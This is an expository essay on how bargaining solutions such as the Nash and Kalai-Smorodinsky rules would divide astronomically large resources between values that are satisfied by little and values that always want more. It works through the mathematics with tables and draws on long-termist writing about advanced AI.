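# Resource-satiable and resource-hungry values in bargaining over AI outcomes

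## Values that are content with little, values that always want more, and bargains between them

A small share of the available resources satisfies a resource-satiable value almost completely, while a resource-hungry value always gains from more resources, in the standard case in direct proportion. The distinction matters for advanced AI because such a system might bring astronomical resources within reach, and one proposal is that it use them to serve a compromise among people whose values conflict. It is disputed whether the usual theories of bargaining treat the two kinds of value fairly in such a compromise.

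Suppose two people are to divide everything an advanced AI could ever reach. One wants a good life for her family and community: health, long lives, pleasant homes, and the company of people she loves. Past some point, another planet does nothing for her. Bostrom (2003) observed in *Astronomical Waste* that, in today's world, extra material resources become less useful for an individual's own welfare quite rapidly once basic needs are met. The other person is a total utilitarian, who holds that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing, so that twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good. For him, ten times the stars would mean ten times the good, because they would support ten times the people. Bostrom supposed that an average star could sustain about 10 billion biological humans, which gives 10²³ people for the roughly 10¹³ stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies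 that includes ours.

### Why a bargain, and why a hypothetical one

Whoever builds a very capable AI has to give it goals, and people disagree about what those should be. The builders could give it the moral theory they believe, but they may be wrong, and everyone who holds another theory has reason to resist them. They could hold a vote, but a majority can then leave a minority with nothing, even when granting the minority's wishes would take almost nothing from the majority. Or they could score each outcome by everyone's values, add up the scores, and choose the highest total. That requires a common unit for weighing, for example, a family's happiness against a million new lives, and no one has found a unit that all sides accept.

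A bargain avoids some of this trouble. Nobody agrees to a deal they consider worse than no deal, and the parties have a reason to keep negotiating as long as some change would help one of them without hurting another. The gains can be very large when the parties need different things. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) imagines a society in which most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group endorses total utilitarianism. The majority turns the Milky Way into a "common-sense utopia", a free, peaceful and abundant society, and the utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies. Each group then gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

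The results of actual negotiations depend on how rich and how patient the parties are, and on who gets to take part. MacAskill expects superintelligent AI to remove some of the obstacles to agreement, since it could make contracts unbreakable and supply tireless delegates to search for deals. But he regards threats as a serious danger. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who cares about them.

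In a hypothetical bargain, the AI works out the deal the parties would reach if they negotiated, then acts on it. The designers specify the parties, what each values, and what would happen if they failed to agree. They can leave out threats and include people who would be excluded from a real negotiation. But they still have to choose a rule for picking the deal, because many different deals would leave everyone better off than no deal.

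A single decision-maker who is unsure which values are right can use the same device. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) mentions a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where delegates for different moral theories negotiate over what to do. The paper offers it as one possible justification for "epsilon-magnanimity", the proposal that society satisfy modest, widely unopposed values once this takes only a minute fraction of resources.

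### How much there is to divide

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, which limits how far anything leaving Earth can ever travel. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region within that limit the affectable universe. Its edge is currently about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calculates that it holds between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars and around 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds up to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. Forethought also uses 20 billion galaxies, and MacAskill uses 10²² stars.

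Bostrom and colleagues estimate that 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars are reachable, which makes the highest published estimate of reachable stars 100,000 times the lowest. They rely on *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which calculates how far self-replicating probes could get at different launch speeds. At half the speed of light the probes reach 116 million galaxies, at 80 percent 762 million, and at 99 percent 4.13 billion. Much of the gap between these galaxy counts and Ord's comes from speed, because volume grows with the cube of distance. Ord notes that a top speed of a tenth of light speed would put only a thousandth as much matter within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes also coast between galaxies and lose speed as space expands. The two calculations also assume different densities of galaxies, with about 170 billion "bright" ones in the observable universe for Armstrong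 and Sandberg and 400 billion for Ord. None of these estimates accounts for the possibility that someone else has already settled part of the territory.

The total number of galaxies mostly doesn't matter in a bargain over percentage shares. It matters when a fixed need has to be converted into a percentage. An entire galaxy, which is surely more than the family-minded person and her community need, would be one part in 20 billion on Forethought's figure. On the lowest count from Armstrong and Sandberg, it would be one part in 116 million, still less than a millionth of one percent.

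### Utility as a record of choices between gambles

Bargaining theory describes each party by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome based on the party's preferences over lotteries (gambles with known odds). The party's worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1. An outcome in between has utility p if the party is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. MacAskill measures the value of futures in the same way, with human extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. A future then has a value above one half only if getting it for certain is better than a coin toss between extinction and a best feasible future.

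The method works for any party whose preferences meet four conditions. The party can rank any two gambles, and its rankings are never circular. If it ranks one outcome between two others, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as the middle one. If it prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble does not reverse the preference. The utility of a gamble is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. MacAskill acknowledges that not every moral view meets these conditions. Some don't rank certain pairs of outcomes, so the standard theory does not cover parties who hold them.

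The zero point and unit of a utility scale are conventions, as they are for temperature. Adding 5 to all of a party's utilities, or multiplying them all by 10, changes none of its choices. So if the family-minded person and the total utilitarian both have a utility of 0.8, they are not necessarily equally well off. Comparing them requires choosing a normalisation, a way of putting different parties' utilities on one scale. A common choice is to set each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, but this assumes that getting everything counts for the same amount whoever gets it.

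### Satiation, ceilings and diminishing returns

Each party receives a share x of all resources, from 0 to 1. The simplest satiable party's utility rises steadily until x reaches a satiation point s, then stops rising. The simplest hungry party's utility equals x. Total utilitarianism is roughly linear in this way because each parcel of resources supports lives whose value does not depend on what happens elsewhere. MacAskill calls such views separable. At small scales a second planet might be worth more or less than the first, for instance because larger economies can specialise, but he expects such effects to level out at the largest scales, where matter is spread roughly evenly.

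The two parties also differ in scope sensitivity, which is how much a judgement of value rises with the quantity of the thing valued. The total utilitarian's judgement rises in proportion to the number of happy lives. The family-minded person's does not, but this need not be an error of arithmetic, because she cares about a particular, limited group of people.

Many curves fall between the kink at s and the straight line. They have diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before. Some have no upper limit. For example, if value grows with the square root of resources, quadrupling the resources always doubles the value. Others are bounded value functions, which never exceed a fixed maximum however many resources a party uses. With the formula x/(x + k), where x is the party's resources and k is a fixed amount, a party gets half of the maximum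 value with k, 90 percent with 9k and 99 percent with 99k, but never reaches the maximum.

A value function can be bounded and still be resource-hungry. Suppose a party values an amount of resources r at r/(r + k), where k is 100 times everything within reach. Half of all resources then give a value of 0.5/100.5, or about 0.00498, and all of them give 1/101, or about 0.00990. Half the resources yield just over half the value, so the party behaves almost exactly like one with a linear function. MacAskill makes the same point about moral views with a very high upper bound.

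An unbounded function can be easy to satisfy, too. Let value be the logarithm of 1 + x/k, with k this time a trillionth of all resources. A share of 1 percent gives the logarithm of about 10¹⁰ and the whole gives the logarithm of about 10¹², so the 1 percent already secures ten twelfths of the attainable value, or 83 percent. With a finite stock to divide, what counts is how much of its attainable value a party gets from a small share. (Whether actual people's desires level off as early as the family-minded person's is a further question, and there are reasons to doubt it.)

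### Double or nothing

Because utilities come from choices between gambles, the shape of the curve also describes the party's attitude to risk. The standard illustration comes from a 2025 remark by Nick Bostrom: would you gamble the world for a chance of getting double? Suppose a party holds a share x of at most half and is offered a gamble that doubles it with probability p and otherwise takes it all away.

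For a linear party, keeping the share is worth x, and a double-or-nothing gamble with probability p of winning is worth p × 2x. At even odds the gamble is worth ½ × 2x = x, so the party is indifferent, although people sometimes describe total utilitarians as willing to bet the world on such a coin toss. At 51 percent the gamble is worth 1.02x, and the party takes it, accepting a 49 percent chance of losing everything.

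Now give the family-minded person a satiation point of 1 percent, and let her hold exactly that. Keeping it is worth 1. If she wins, she has 2 percent, which is also worth 1, and if she loses she has 0, so the gamble is worth p. She refuses unless winning is certain, and even a 99 percent chance will not do. When she holds less, the answer can change:

- With 0.8 percent, she has a utility of 0.8. An even gamble gives her ½ × 1 = 0.5, because anything above 1 percent adds nothing, and she refuses.
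- With 0.4 percent, she has 0.4. An even gamble gives her ½ × 0.8 = 0.4, and she is indifferent, just like the total utilitarian.

She is averse to risk only when a gamble could take her past the bend, whereas a party with a smoothly curved utility function is averse to risk at every level of resources. If utility is the square root of the party's share, a guaranteed half of everything has a utility of about 0.71 and an even chance of all or nothing is worth 0.5, so the party would give up the guaranteed half only for at least a 71 percent chance of getting everything. In general, if a curve bends downward, the straight line between any two of its points runs below it, and the value of a gamble between those points lies on the line. This is why diminishing returns in resources and risk aversion (preferring a sure amount of resources to a gamble with the same average) are the same property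 of a utility function. Bostrom and colleagues move directly from one to the other when discussing wealth, and they suggest that power works similarly, since most people would much rather have certain control over their own life than a 10 percent chance of control over ten lives.

Someone might think that two happy worlds are twice as good as one and still refuse to risk the one for a somewhat better than even chance of two. If her refusal reflects her preferences over lotteries, her utility function is curved, and bargaining theory treats her the same as someone who values the second world less. She could instead rank the gamble higher but believe that taking it would be wrong. MacAskill leaves room for this view when he compares a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of a common-sense utopia confined to our solar system. If value is proportional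 to the number of stars, and there are 10²² of them, the utopia is worth about 10⁻²² of the best future and the gamble about 10⁻⁵, which makes the gamble about 10¹⁷ times as good. A linear view of value implies that ranking, but it does not by itself imply that taking the gamble is permissible.

### The disagreement point and two rules for choosing a deal

*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) defines a bargaining problem by the set of utility pairs that feasible agreements would give the two parties, together with the pair for the status quo. The status quo pair is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. If the disagreement point is (d₁, d₂) and a possible deal gives utilities (u₁, u₂), then party 1 gains u₁ − d₁ from the deal.

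In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed what is now the best-known rule. Among all feasible deals that leave neither party below its disagreement point, the Nash solution is the one that maximises the product of the gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

If one party gains nothing, the product of the two parties' gains is zero, however much the other gains. A deal with gains of 4 and 4 (product 16) beats one with gains of 7 and 2 (product 14), even though the second has the larger sum. A small change raises the product when one party's gain grows by a larger percentage than the other's shrinks.

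Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from a different set of four axioms and showed that exactly one solution satisfies them. It uses the most that each party could hope for. Let a₁ be the highest utility party 1 can reach in any feasible deal that keeps party 2 at or above d₂, and define a₂ in the same way. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome, meaning one that no other deal could improve on for one party without cost to the other, at which

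(u₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂)

Each party gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. If the parties could gain at most 10 and 5, then gains of 6 and 3 would give each party 60 percent. The solution is the feasible deal with the highest shared percentage.

The rules differ in how they respond when the options change. Under Nash's rule, if some options disappear but the chosen deal is still available, the choice stays the same. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* calls this property independence. Kalai and Smorodinsky worried about a different case, which *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* recounts. Suppose new options raise the most that party 2 can get at every level of utility party 1 might have. Nash's rule may still leave party 2 with less than before,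 which Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms exclude.

Neither the Nash rule nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule needs a common unit of utility. Multiplying all of party 1's utilities by 10 makes every Nash product 10 times as large, so the same deal still comes first. In the Kalai-Smorodinsky equation, the top and bottom of party 1's fraction both grow tenfold, so the fraction doesn't change. This is a large part of the rules' appeal for a compromise between values, where the parties have no shared unit for measuring how much they care.

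### The two standard parties

To make the calculations concrete, set the satiation point at s = 1 percent. If x is the share that goes to the satiable party, its utility is

x/0.01 for shares up to 1 percent, and 1 for anything beyond.

The hungry party receives the remaining share, 1 − x, and its utility equals that share. In the simplest version, neither party gets anything without a deal, so the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the satiable party doesn't care what the hungry party does with its share. Relaxing either assumption can change the division.

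| Share to the satiable party | Satiable party's utility | Hungry party's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25% | 0.25 | 0.9975 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

One percent, or 200 million galaxies on Forethought's figure, is a generous share for a family and its community. A smaller number would be more realistic, but 1 percent makes the decimals easier to read.

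On a graph with the satiable party's utility on the horizontal axis and the hungry party's on the vertical axis, the feasible deals fill a square except for a thin sliver at the top, where the edge slopes from a height of 1 on the left to 0.99 on the right. The hungry party gives up that 0.01 of utility to take the satiable party from nothing to complete satisfaction.

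## What the main bargaining solutions give to each kind of value

When one satiable party bargains with one hungry party, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both give the satiable party about 1 percent of all resources and the hungry party about 99 percent. Their results differ more when the satiable party needs more, when its utility levels off gradually, or when millions of hungry people compete with each other.

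### One party of each kind

As long as the satiable party's share x is at most 1 percent, its utility is x/0.01 and the hungry party's is 1 − x. The Nash product is then

(x/0.01) × (1 − x) = 100x(1 − x)

This expression grows with x until x reaches one half, so it is still growing when x is 1 percent, where it equals 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99. Beyond 1 percent, the satiable party's utility stays at 1, so the product is 1 − x, which shrinks as x grows. The product therefore peaks at exactly 1 percent, which gives the satiable party everything it wants and the hungry party 99 percent of what it wants.

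The product of the two utilities peaks far from an even split because a small transfer to the satiable party raises its utility by a much larger percentage than it lowers the hungry party's. Raising the satiable party's share from 0.5 to 0.6 percent increases its utility by a fifth and lowers the hungry party's by a tenth of a percent, from 0.995 to 0.994. Such transfers raise the product until the satiable party has no use for more.

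Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, both parties must reach the same fraction of their greatest possible gain. Each could reach a utility of 1, so the condition is

x/0.01 = 1 − x

Multiplying by 0.01 gives x = 0.01 − 0.01x, so 1.01x = 0.01 and x is about 0.0099. The satiable party gets 0.99 percent of resources, and both parties reach 99.0 percent of their ideal. For any satiation point s, the satiable party's share is s/(1 + s), and both parties reach 1/(1 + s) of their ideal.

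The philosopher David Gauthier reached the same division by asking how much rational people would concede. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), a party's relative concession is the fraction of its greatest possible gain that it gives up, and the parties choose the deal that minimizes the largest relative concession. In the Nash deal, the satiable party concedes nothing and the hungry party concedes 1 percent. If the satiable party gives back about a hundredth of a percentage point of all resources, both concede 0.99 percent, and no deal can bring both concessions below that.

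The two rules give nearly the same result when needs are more realistic. Suppose the satiable party wants one galaxy out of 20 billion. The Nash rule gives it the whole galaxy. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it all but one 20-billionth of the galaxy, a shortfall of about 25 stars if the 20 billion galaxies contain 10²² stars in total.

The gap widens as the satiation point rises. In the table, a party's satisfaction is its utility as a percentage of what it would get from having everything.

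| Satiation point | Satiable party's share, Nash | Satisfaction under Nash (satiable, hungry) | Satiable party's share, Kalai-Smorodinsky | Satisfaction of both under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100%, 99% | 0.99% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 100%, 90% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 100%, 50% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 80% | 50% | 62.5%, 50% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| 100% | 50% | 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |

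The Nash rule gives the satiable party whatever it needs, up to half of all resources. This is more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it at every satiation point below 100 percent. If the satiable party needs half of all resources, for example, Nash fully satisfies it and leaves the hungry party half satisfied, whereas Kalai-Smorodinsky leaves both two-thirds satisfied.

Both patterns are familiar from dividing a bankrupt firm's assets among its creditors. Dagan and Volij (1993), in *The Bankruptcy Problem*, treated such disputes as bargaining problems and showed that well-known bargaining solutions produce old rules for settling them. Suppose one creditor claims 1 and another claims 100, but only 100 is available. One traditional rule, which Arin and Benito-Ostolaza call constrained equal awards, divides the assets equally except that nobody gets more than they claim. It pays 1 and 99,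 as does the Nash solution. Proportional division pays each creditor the same fraction of their claim, here 100/101, which matches the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

The comparison also explains why the hungry party gets so much under the Nash solution. Both parties start out entitled to half of everything, and the hungry party then also gets the 49 percent that the satiable party has no use for.

### Two hungry parties

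When both parties are resource-hungry, neither leaves any resources unclaimed for the other. If one party gets a share x, their utilities are x and 1 − x. The Nash solution maximizes the product x(1 − x), which peaks at 0.25 when each party gets half. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires x = 1 − x, so it also gives each party half.

The parties can have different weights. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine a bargain among the moral theories that a person finds plausible. They raise each theory's gain to the power of its probability and multiply the results. For two linear parties with weights p and 1 − p, this rule maximises xᵖ(1 − x)¹⁻ᵖ, where x is the first party's share of the resources. The maximum is at x = p, so a resource-hungry party with 30 percent of the weight gets 30 percent of the resources.

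Weights matter much less to a satiable party. In the standard case, the weighted product also rises until the party's share x equals its weight p, unless the party is satisfied first, so the party gets the smaller of its weight and its satiation point. A party with a satiation point of 1 percent gets its full 1 percent whether its weight is 50 percent or 2 percent, and loses only if its weight falls below 1 percent. A party that wants a single galaxy would be fully satisfied with a weight of one in 20 billion.

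Two hungry parties also gain little from bargaining. If they tossed a fair coin for everything, each would have an expected utility of 0.5, the same as the bargain gives them. The Nash rule ranks the coin toss and the even split equally, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count against it. They describe a donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals, and doubt that people who would like to split the budget would be just as happy to toss a coin for all of it. A satiable and a hungry party do far better by bargaining, because the coin toss would again give each an expected utility of 0.5, while the Nash deal gives them 1 and 0.99.

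Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) also concludes that moral views that are linear in resources are unlikely to gain much by trading with each other. The exception is a "hybrid good", a single use of resources that both views value highly. For example, if one view values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, their proponents could populate their galaxies with beings who are both blissful and wise. In a numerical example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, one option is worth 1 to the first party and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and a third is worth 0.7 to both. The product of the two parties' values is 0.49 for the third option and 0.25 for an even split between the first two, and the weighted Nash rule selects the third option for any weight between 0.3 and 0.7.

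### Adding utilities instead of multiplying them

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) contrasts the Nash product with the "utilitarian" method, which picks the outcome with the largest sum of utilities. It treats the product as one version of a "contractualist" approach, whose aim is a solution that the parties would agree to. The sum can give the same division as the Nash product or a completely different one, depending on the units used to measure utility.

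Start with both utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Up to the satiation point, the sum is

x/0.01 + (1 − x) = 1 + 99x

It rises to 1.99 at x = 1 percent, then falls as 2 − x. The satiable party gets its 1 percent, as under Nash.

Now suppose that someone has found a common unit for the two parties' values. On this scale, full satisfaction of the satiable party is worth 1, and giving the hungry party everything is worth B. Up to the satiation point, the sum becomes

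x/0.01 + B(1 − x) = B + (100 − B)x

If B is less than 100, the sum rises with x, so the satiable party gets 1 percent. If B is more than 100, the sum falls with x, so the satiable party gets nothing. For example, when B is 200, giving everything to the hungry party yields a sum of 200, while giving the satiable party 1 percent yields 1 + 198 = 199. If B is exactly 100, the sum is the same for every x from 0 to 1 percent.

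In general the threshold for B is 1/s, because maximizing the sum gives each unit of resources to whoever gets more value from it. The satiable party gets 1/s of value per unit until it is satisfied, and the hungry party always gets B per unit. Suppose the common unit of value is one happy life, and the family-minded person's community wants a planet where the total utilitarian could settle a million times as many equally happy people. Maximizing the sum gives him the planet. Her community keeps it only if she can produce at least as many happy lives there as he can, or if the common unit counts something besides lives.

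Maximizing the sum of utilities has a different weakness when both parties are resource-hungry. On 0-to-1 scales their utilities always add up to 1, so every split gives the same total, whether it is even or gives one party everything. Stretching one party's scale by 1 percent then gives that party all the resources, but it doesn't change the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky shares.

A weighted sum can still reproduce the choice of a bargaining rule. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, notes that every efficient outcome maximises a weighted sum for some choice of weights. At a kink in the boundary of the set of feasible deals, a range of weights will work. The Nash deal in the standard case is at such a kink, so it maximises the sum for any B from 0 to 100. The Kalai-Smorodinsky deal maximises the sum only when B = 100, and every other deal on the sloping edge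 then gives the same total.

Treutlein prefers to pick the outcome by a bargaining solution and work out the weights afterwards. One of his requirements for a compromise is that everyone gains from it, and a sum with B above 100 fails this test, since the satiable party ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. (Which common scale is right, if any, is part of the dispute over whether bargaining gives hungry values too little.)

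### When satisfaction tapers off

Few desires stop abruptly at a fixed amount. A satiable party whose utility curve bends gradually can get several times more than 1 percent, even when the curve rises as steeply at the start as one that levels off abruptly.

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, analyse two parties who divide a fixed stock into shares x and 1 − x, with utilities from 0 to 1 and nothing for either party without a deal. If u is the first party's utility and v the second's, the Nash solution for smooth curves satisfies

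u′(x)/u(x) + v′(x)/v(x) = 0

Here u′ is the rate at which u changes with x. A hungry party has v = 1 − x, so the condition becomes u′(x)/u(x) = 1/(1 − x).

Multiplying both sides by x shows that the ratio of the first party's share to the hungry party's, x/(1 − x), equals the elasticity of the first party's utility. This elasticity is the percentage by which its utility grows when its share grows by 1 percent. A party whose utility rises by 0.3 percent for every 1 percent increase in its resources therefore gets 0.3 times as much as the hungry party. In the standard case, the satiable party's elasticity is 1 below its satiation point, which would entitle it to half of everything, and 0 above that point, so its share stops there. Economists usually state this pattern as a theorem that a more risk-averse bargainer gets less.

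Take first the bounded utility function 1 − exp(−x/0.01). It approaches 1 quickly: 1 percent of resources gives a utility of 0.63, 2 percent gives 0.86 and 3 percent gives 0.95. Let t be the party's share in percentage points, so that t = x/0.01. Then u′/u is 100/(eᵗ − 1), and the hungry party's side of the condition is 100/(100 − t). Setting them equal gives

eᵗ + t = 101

The solution is t ≈ 4.57. The satiable party gets about 4.6 percent of resources, which makes it 99 percent satisfied, and the hungry party gets the remaining 95.4 percent.

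The function log(1 + x/0.01) has the same slope at zero but no upper limit. The Nash condition becomes

(1 + t) × log(1 + t) = 100 − t

and the solution is t ≈ 23.1. This party gets 23 percent of resources, five times as much as the party with the exponential curve, yet reaches only 69 percent of the utility it would get from everything.

The next table adds the other curves mentioned so far. In an example from Treutlein, one party has a linear curve and the other has a square-root curve. The party with the square-root curve needs half a unit of resources for its first unit of value and 9.5 for its tenth.

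| Utility from share x | Share under Nash | Satisfaction under Nash (this party, hungry party) | Share under Kalai-Smorodinsky | Satisfaction of both under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/0.01, stopping at 1 | 1% | 100%, 99% | 0.99% | 99% |
| 1 − exp(−x/0.01) | 4.6% | 99%, 95% | 3.4% | 97% |
| x/(x + 0.01) | 9.0% | 91%, 91% | 9.0% | 91% |
| log(1 + x/0.01) | 23.1% | 69%, 77% | 27.5% | 73% |
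| square root of x | 33.3% | 58%, 67% | 38.2% | 62% |
| x | 50% | 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |

Nash gives the party with the curved utility function more than Kalai-Smorodinsky does when the curve flattens quickly, and less when it keeps climbing. The two rules agree exactly for x/(x + 0.01). In that case, the set of feasible deals is symmetric once both parties' utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1, so both rules give the parties equal utility on that scale.

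The shape of the utility curve matters even more when the need is smaller. If the 1 percent in the formulas is replaced by one galaxy out of 20 billion, the Nash solution gives one galaxy to the party whose utility stops rising abruptly and 24 to the party with the exponential curve. The party with the formula x/(x + k) gets about 141,000 galaxies, less than a thousandth of 1 percent of the total. The logarithmic party gets about 920 million, or 4.6 percent. The square-root party still gets a third of everything, because its formula has no parameter for the size of the need.

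The first four parties value the first galaxy roughly equally. They differ in how much they value the billionth, but they could hardly notice this difference in any choice they face today. So a claim that some group would be content with a tiny share depends on how much that group would value resources in amounts far beyond anyone's experience.

### Eight billion people

The Nash rule extends to any number of parties, with one gain in the product for each person. *Sharing a Risky Cake* (Baqaee and Watt, 2010) credits John Harsanyi with generalising Nash's two-person theorem in this way. The paper also writes out the simple case of dividing a cake of known size between two people, which has the same structure as the division of resources here.

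Suppose the parties are all 8 billion people alive today, with equal weight, and they are dividing the 20 billion galaxies that Ord estimates are within reach. One percent of the people, or 80 million, are resource-hungry, and each wants as many galaxies as possible for their own purposes. The other 7.92 billion are satiable, and one star is enough to satisfy each of them completely.

The Nash rule first satisfies the satiable people. All their stars together come to 7.92 billion, or about 1.6 percent of one average galaxy, if a galaxy holds 500 billion stars. Practically all of the 20 billion galaxies are left for the hungry people. Among them, equal shares give the largest product. If one had 300 galaxies and another 200, the product of their holdings would be 60,000, and evening them out to 250 each would raise it to 62,500. So each hungry person gets

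20 billion / 80 million = 250 galaxies

An equal division among all 8 billion people would give everyone 2.5 galaxies. People with resource-hungry values get 100 times as much because they are only 1 percent of the population. If they were 10 percent, they would get 25 galaxies each, and if they were half, they would get 5.

The result depends on how much the satiable people want and on the shape of their utility functions. If each of them needed a whole galaxy, they would use 7.92 billion, and the remaining 12.08 billion would give each hungry person 151. If each needed 2.5 galaxies, the hungry would get no more than the satiable. If each satiable person has a logarithmic utility function with a scale of one star, the Nash rule gives each of them about 2 galaxies and each hungry person about 55 instead of 250. With an exponential function on the same scale, each satiable person would get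 about 32 stars, and each hungry person would still get 250 galaxies.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is close to Nash in the two-party case but goes badly wrong in this population. It gives everyone the same fraction, f, of their ideal outcome. A hungry person's ideal is all 20 billion galaxies, so the 80 million hungry people alone use 80 million × f × 20 billion galaxies. Only 20 billion exist, so f is about one 80-millionth. Each hungry person again gets about 250 galaxies, and a person who wants one star gets an 80-millionth of a star. If each hungry person gave up just 99 of their 125 trillion stars, every satiable person could be completely satisfied, but the rule doesn't allow this because satiable people would then get a larger fraction of their ideal than hungry people.

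The problem disappears if the hungry people negotiate as a single bloc and divide its share afterwards. The bloc's ideal is 20 billion galaxies and it can have almost all of them, so every satiable person can have almost a whole star. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, whether the 7.92 billion satiable people get this much therefore depends on whether the designers count the hungry people as one party or as 80 million. Under Nash, the satiable people get their stars either way.

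It also matters whether the hungry people want different things. If all 80 million were total utilitarians who agreed on exactly what to build, they would not have to divide the galaxies, and each would regard nearly all 20 billion as well used. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the weighted Nash rule treats identical copies of a party as one party with their combined weight. But Forethought observes that two people who both accept classical utilitarianism may still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently, so each might regard the other's galaxies as largely wasted.

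Maximizing the sum of utilities on a 0-to-1 scale would also satisfy the satiable people first, since a star is worth 1 to each of them and only 10⁻²² to a hungry person. But it wouldn't determine how to divide the rest among the hungry people, because giving each of them 250 galaxies produces the same sum as giving one of them all 20 billion.

### Resources and satisfaction

Under the Nash solution, the party that gets more resources often ends up less satisfied. In the standard case, the resource-hungry party gets 99 times as many resources as the satiable one, but it is 99 percent satisfied while the satiable party is 100 percent satisfied.

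In the population of 8 billion, a hungry person has 250 galaxies, about 125 trillion times as much as the one star a satiable person has. Yet the satiable person has everything she wants, while the hungry person has one 80-millionth of what he wants. Equal division would remove the inequality in resources. Kalai-Smorodinsky would remove the inequality in how fully people's wants are met, but in this case it would do so by leaving almost everyone with almost none of what they want.

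People who judge fairness by resources will think the satiable person is treated unfairly, while people who judge it by satisfaction will think the resource-hungry person is.

The two rankings agree for some curves. When the party with the logarithmic utility function bargains with a hungry party, it gets 23 percent of resources and 69 percent satisfaction, while the hungry party gets 77 percent on both measures.

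## The view that satisfying modest values cheaply is a strength of bargaining

In the standard case, the family-minded person gets everything she wants and the total utilitarian gets 99 percent of what he wants. Some writers on the long-term future see outcomes like this as one of the best reasons to favour compromise. When a party needs very little, a rich civilisation can meet that need with almost no loss to anyone else, so leaving the party with nothing would be a great waste. Critics object that a small share can be unfair even to someone who is content with it. Defenders care more about how much each party gets of what it values than about the size of its share.

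### Generosity in a very rich world

Bostrom and colleagues arrive at epsilon-magnanimity by thinking about economic growth rather than bargaining. (In mathematics, epsilon usually denotes a very small positive number.) They imagine a world economy so large that 5 percent of it would pay everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. For the 7.6 billion people of 2018, that income would total $304 trillion, so the economy would have to produce about $6.1 quadrillion a year. This is 75 times world output in 2017 at market exchange rates, or just under 50 times after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries.

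Growth on that scale takes about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, so at that rate it would take about 210 years with a constant population. But the economist Robin Hanson expects much faster growth once machines can match human intelligence, with the economy doubling every year or even every month.

In 2017, dividing the world's entire output equally would have given each person only $11,000, or $17,000 adjusted for purchasing power. A basic income today has to be much less generous than one in a richer world, takes a larger fraction of output, and might lead many people to stop working. Someone who opposes it now because of the cost could therefore support it in a richer world without changing their values.

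Bostrom and colleagues also consider foreign aid from a single rich state. If a poor state gives 0.1 percent of its output instead of nothing, few people elsewhere will notice. But a state might become so rich that 0.1 percent would give everyone in the world an excellent life. Giving each person $40,000 this way would take an economy about 3,750 times the size of the world economy in 2017. Whether such a state gives 0.1 percent or 10 percent matters much less than whether it gives anything at all.

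This changes what a supporter of generosity should aim for. Suppose one policy creates a 50 percent chance that the state gives 10 percent and a 50 percent chance that it gives nothing, while another guarantees 0.1 percent. The average gift is 50 times as large under the first policy, but the world's poor have a 50 percent chance of staying poor. Bostrom and colleagues would prioritize the guarantee, though they add that giving more would still be good.

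In their third example, a planner cares mostly about consumers, who want cheap meat, and only slightly about farm animals. She permits factory farming while the economy is small and discourages it once the economy is large enough. Suppose her utility from total income Y is log Y, and ending factory farming costs a fixed amount C and adds a fixed amount w to her utility. When Y is much larger than C, paying C lowers log Y by about C/Y, so she ends factory farming once Y exceeds roughly C/w. A planner who cares a thousandth as much about animals waits until the economy is a thousand times as large, and one who doesn't care about them at all never acts.

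The calculation assumes that the cost stays fixed. If people ate more meat as they grew richer and C rose in proportion to Y, growth would make no difference. It also assumes that the planner gets diminishing returns from income. If she valued income linearly, ending factory farming would always cost her C, and she would not change her mind however rich the economy became. (Bostrom and colleagues expect that good meat substitutes would eventually remove the conflict altogether.)

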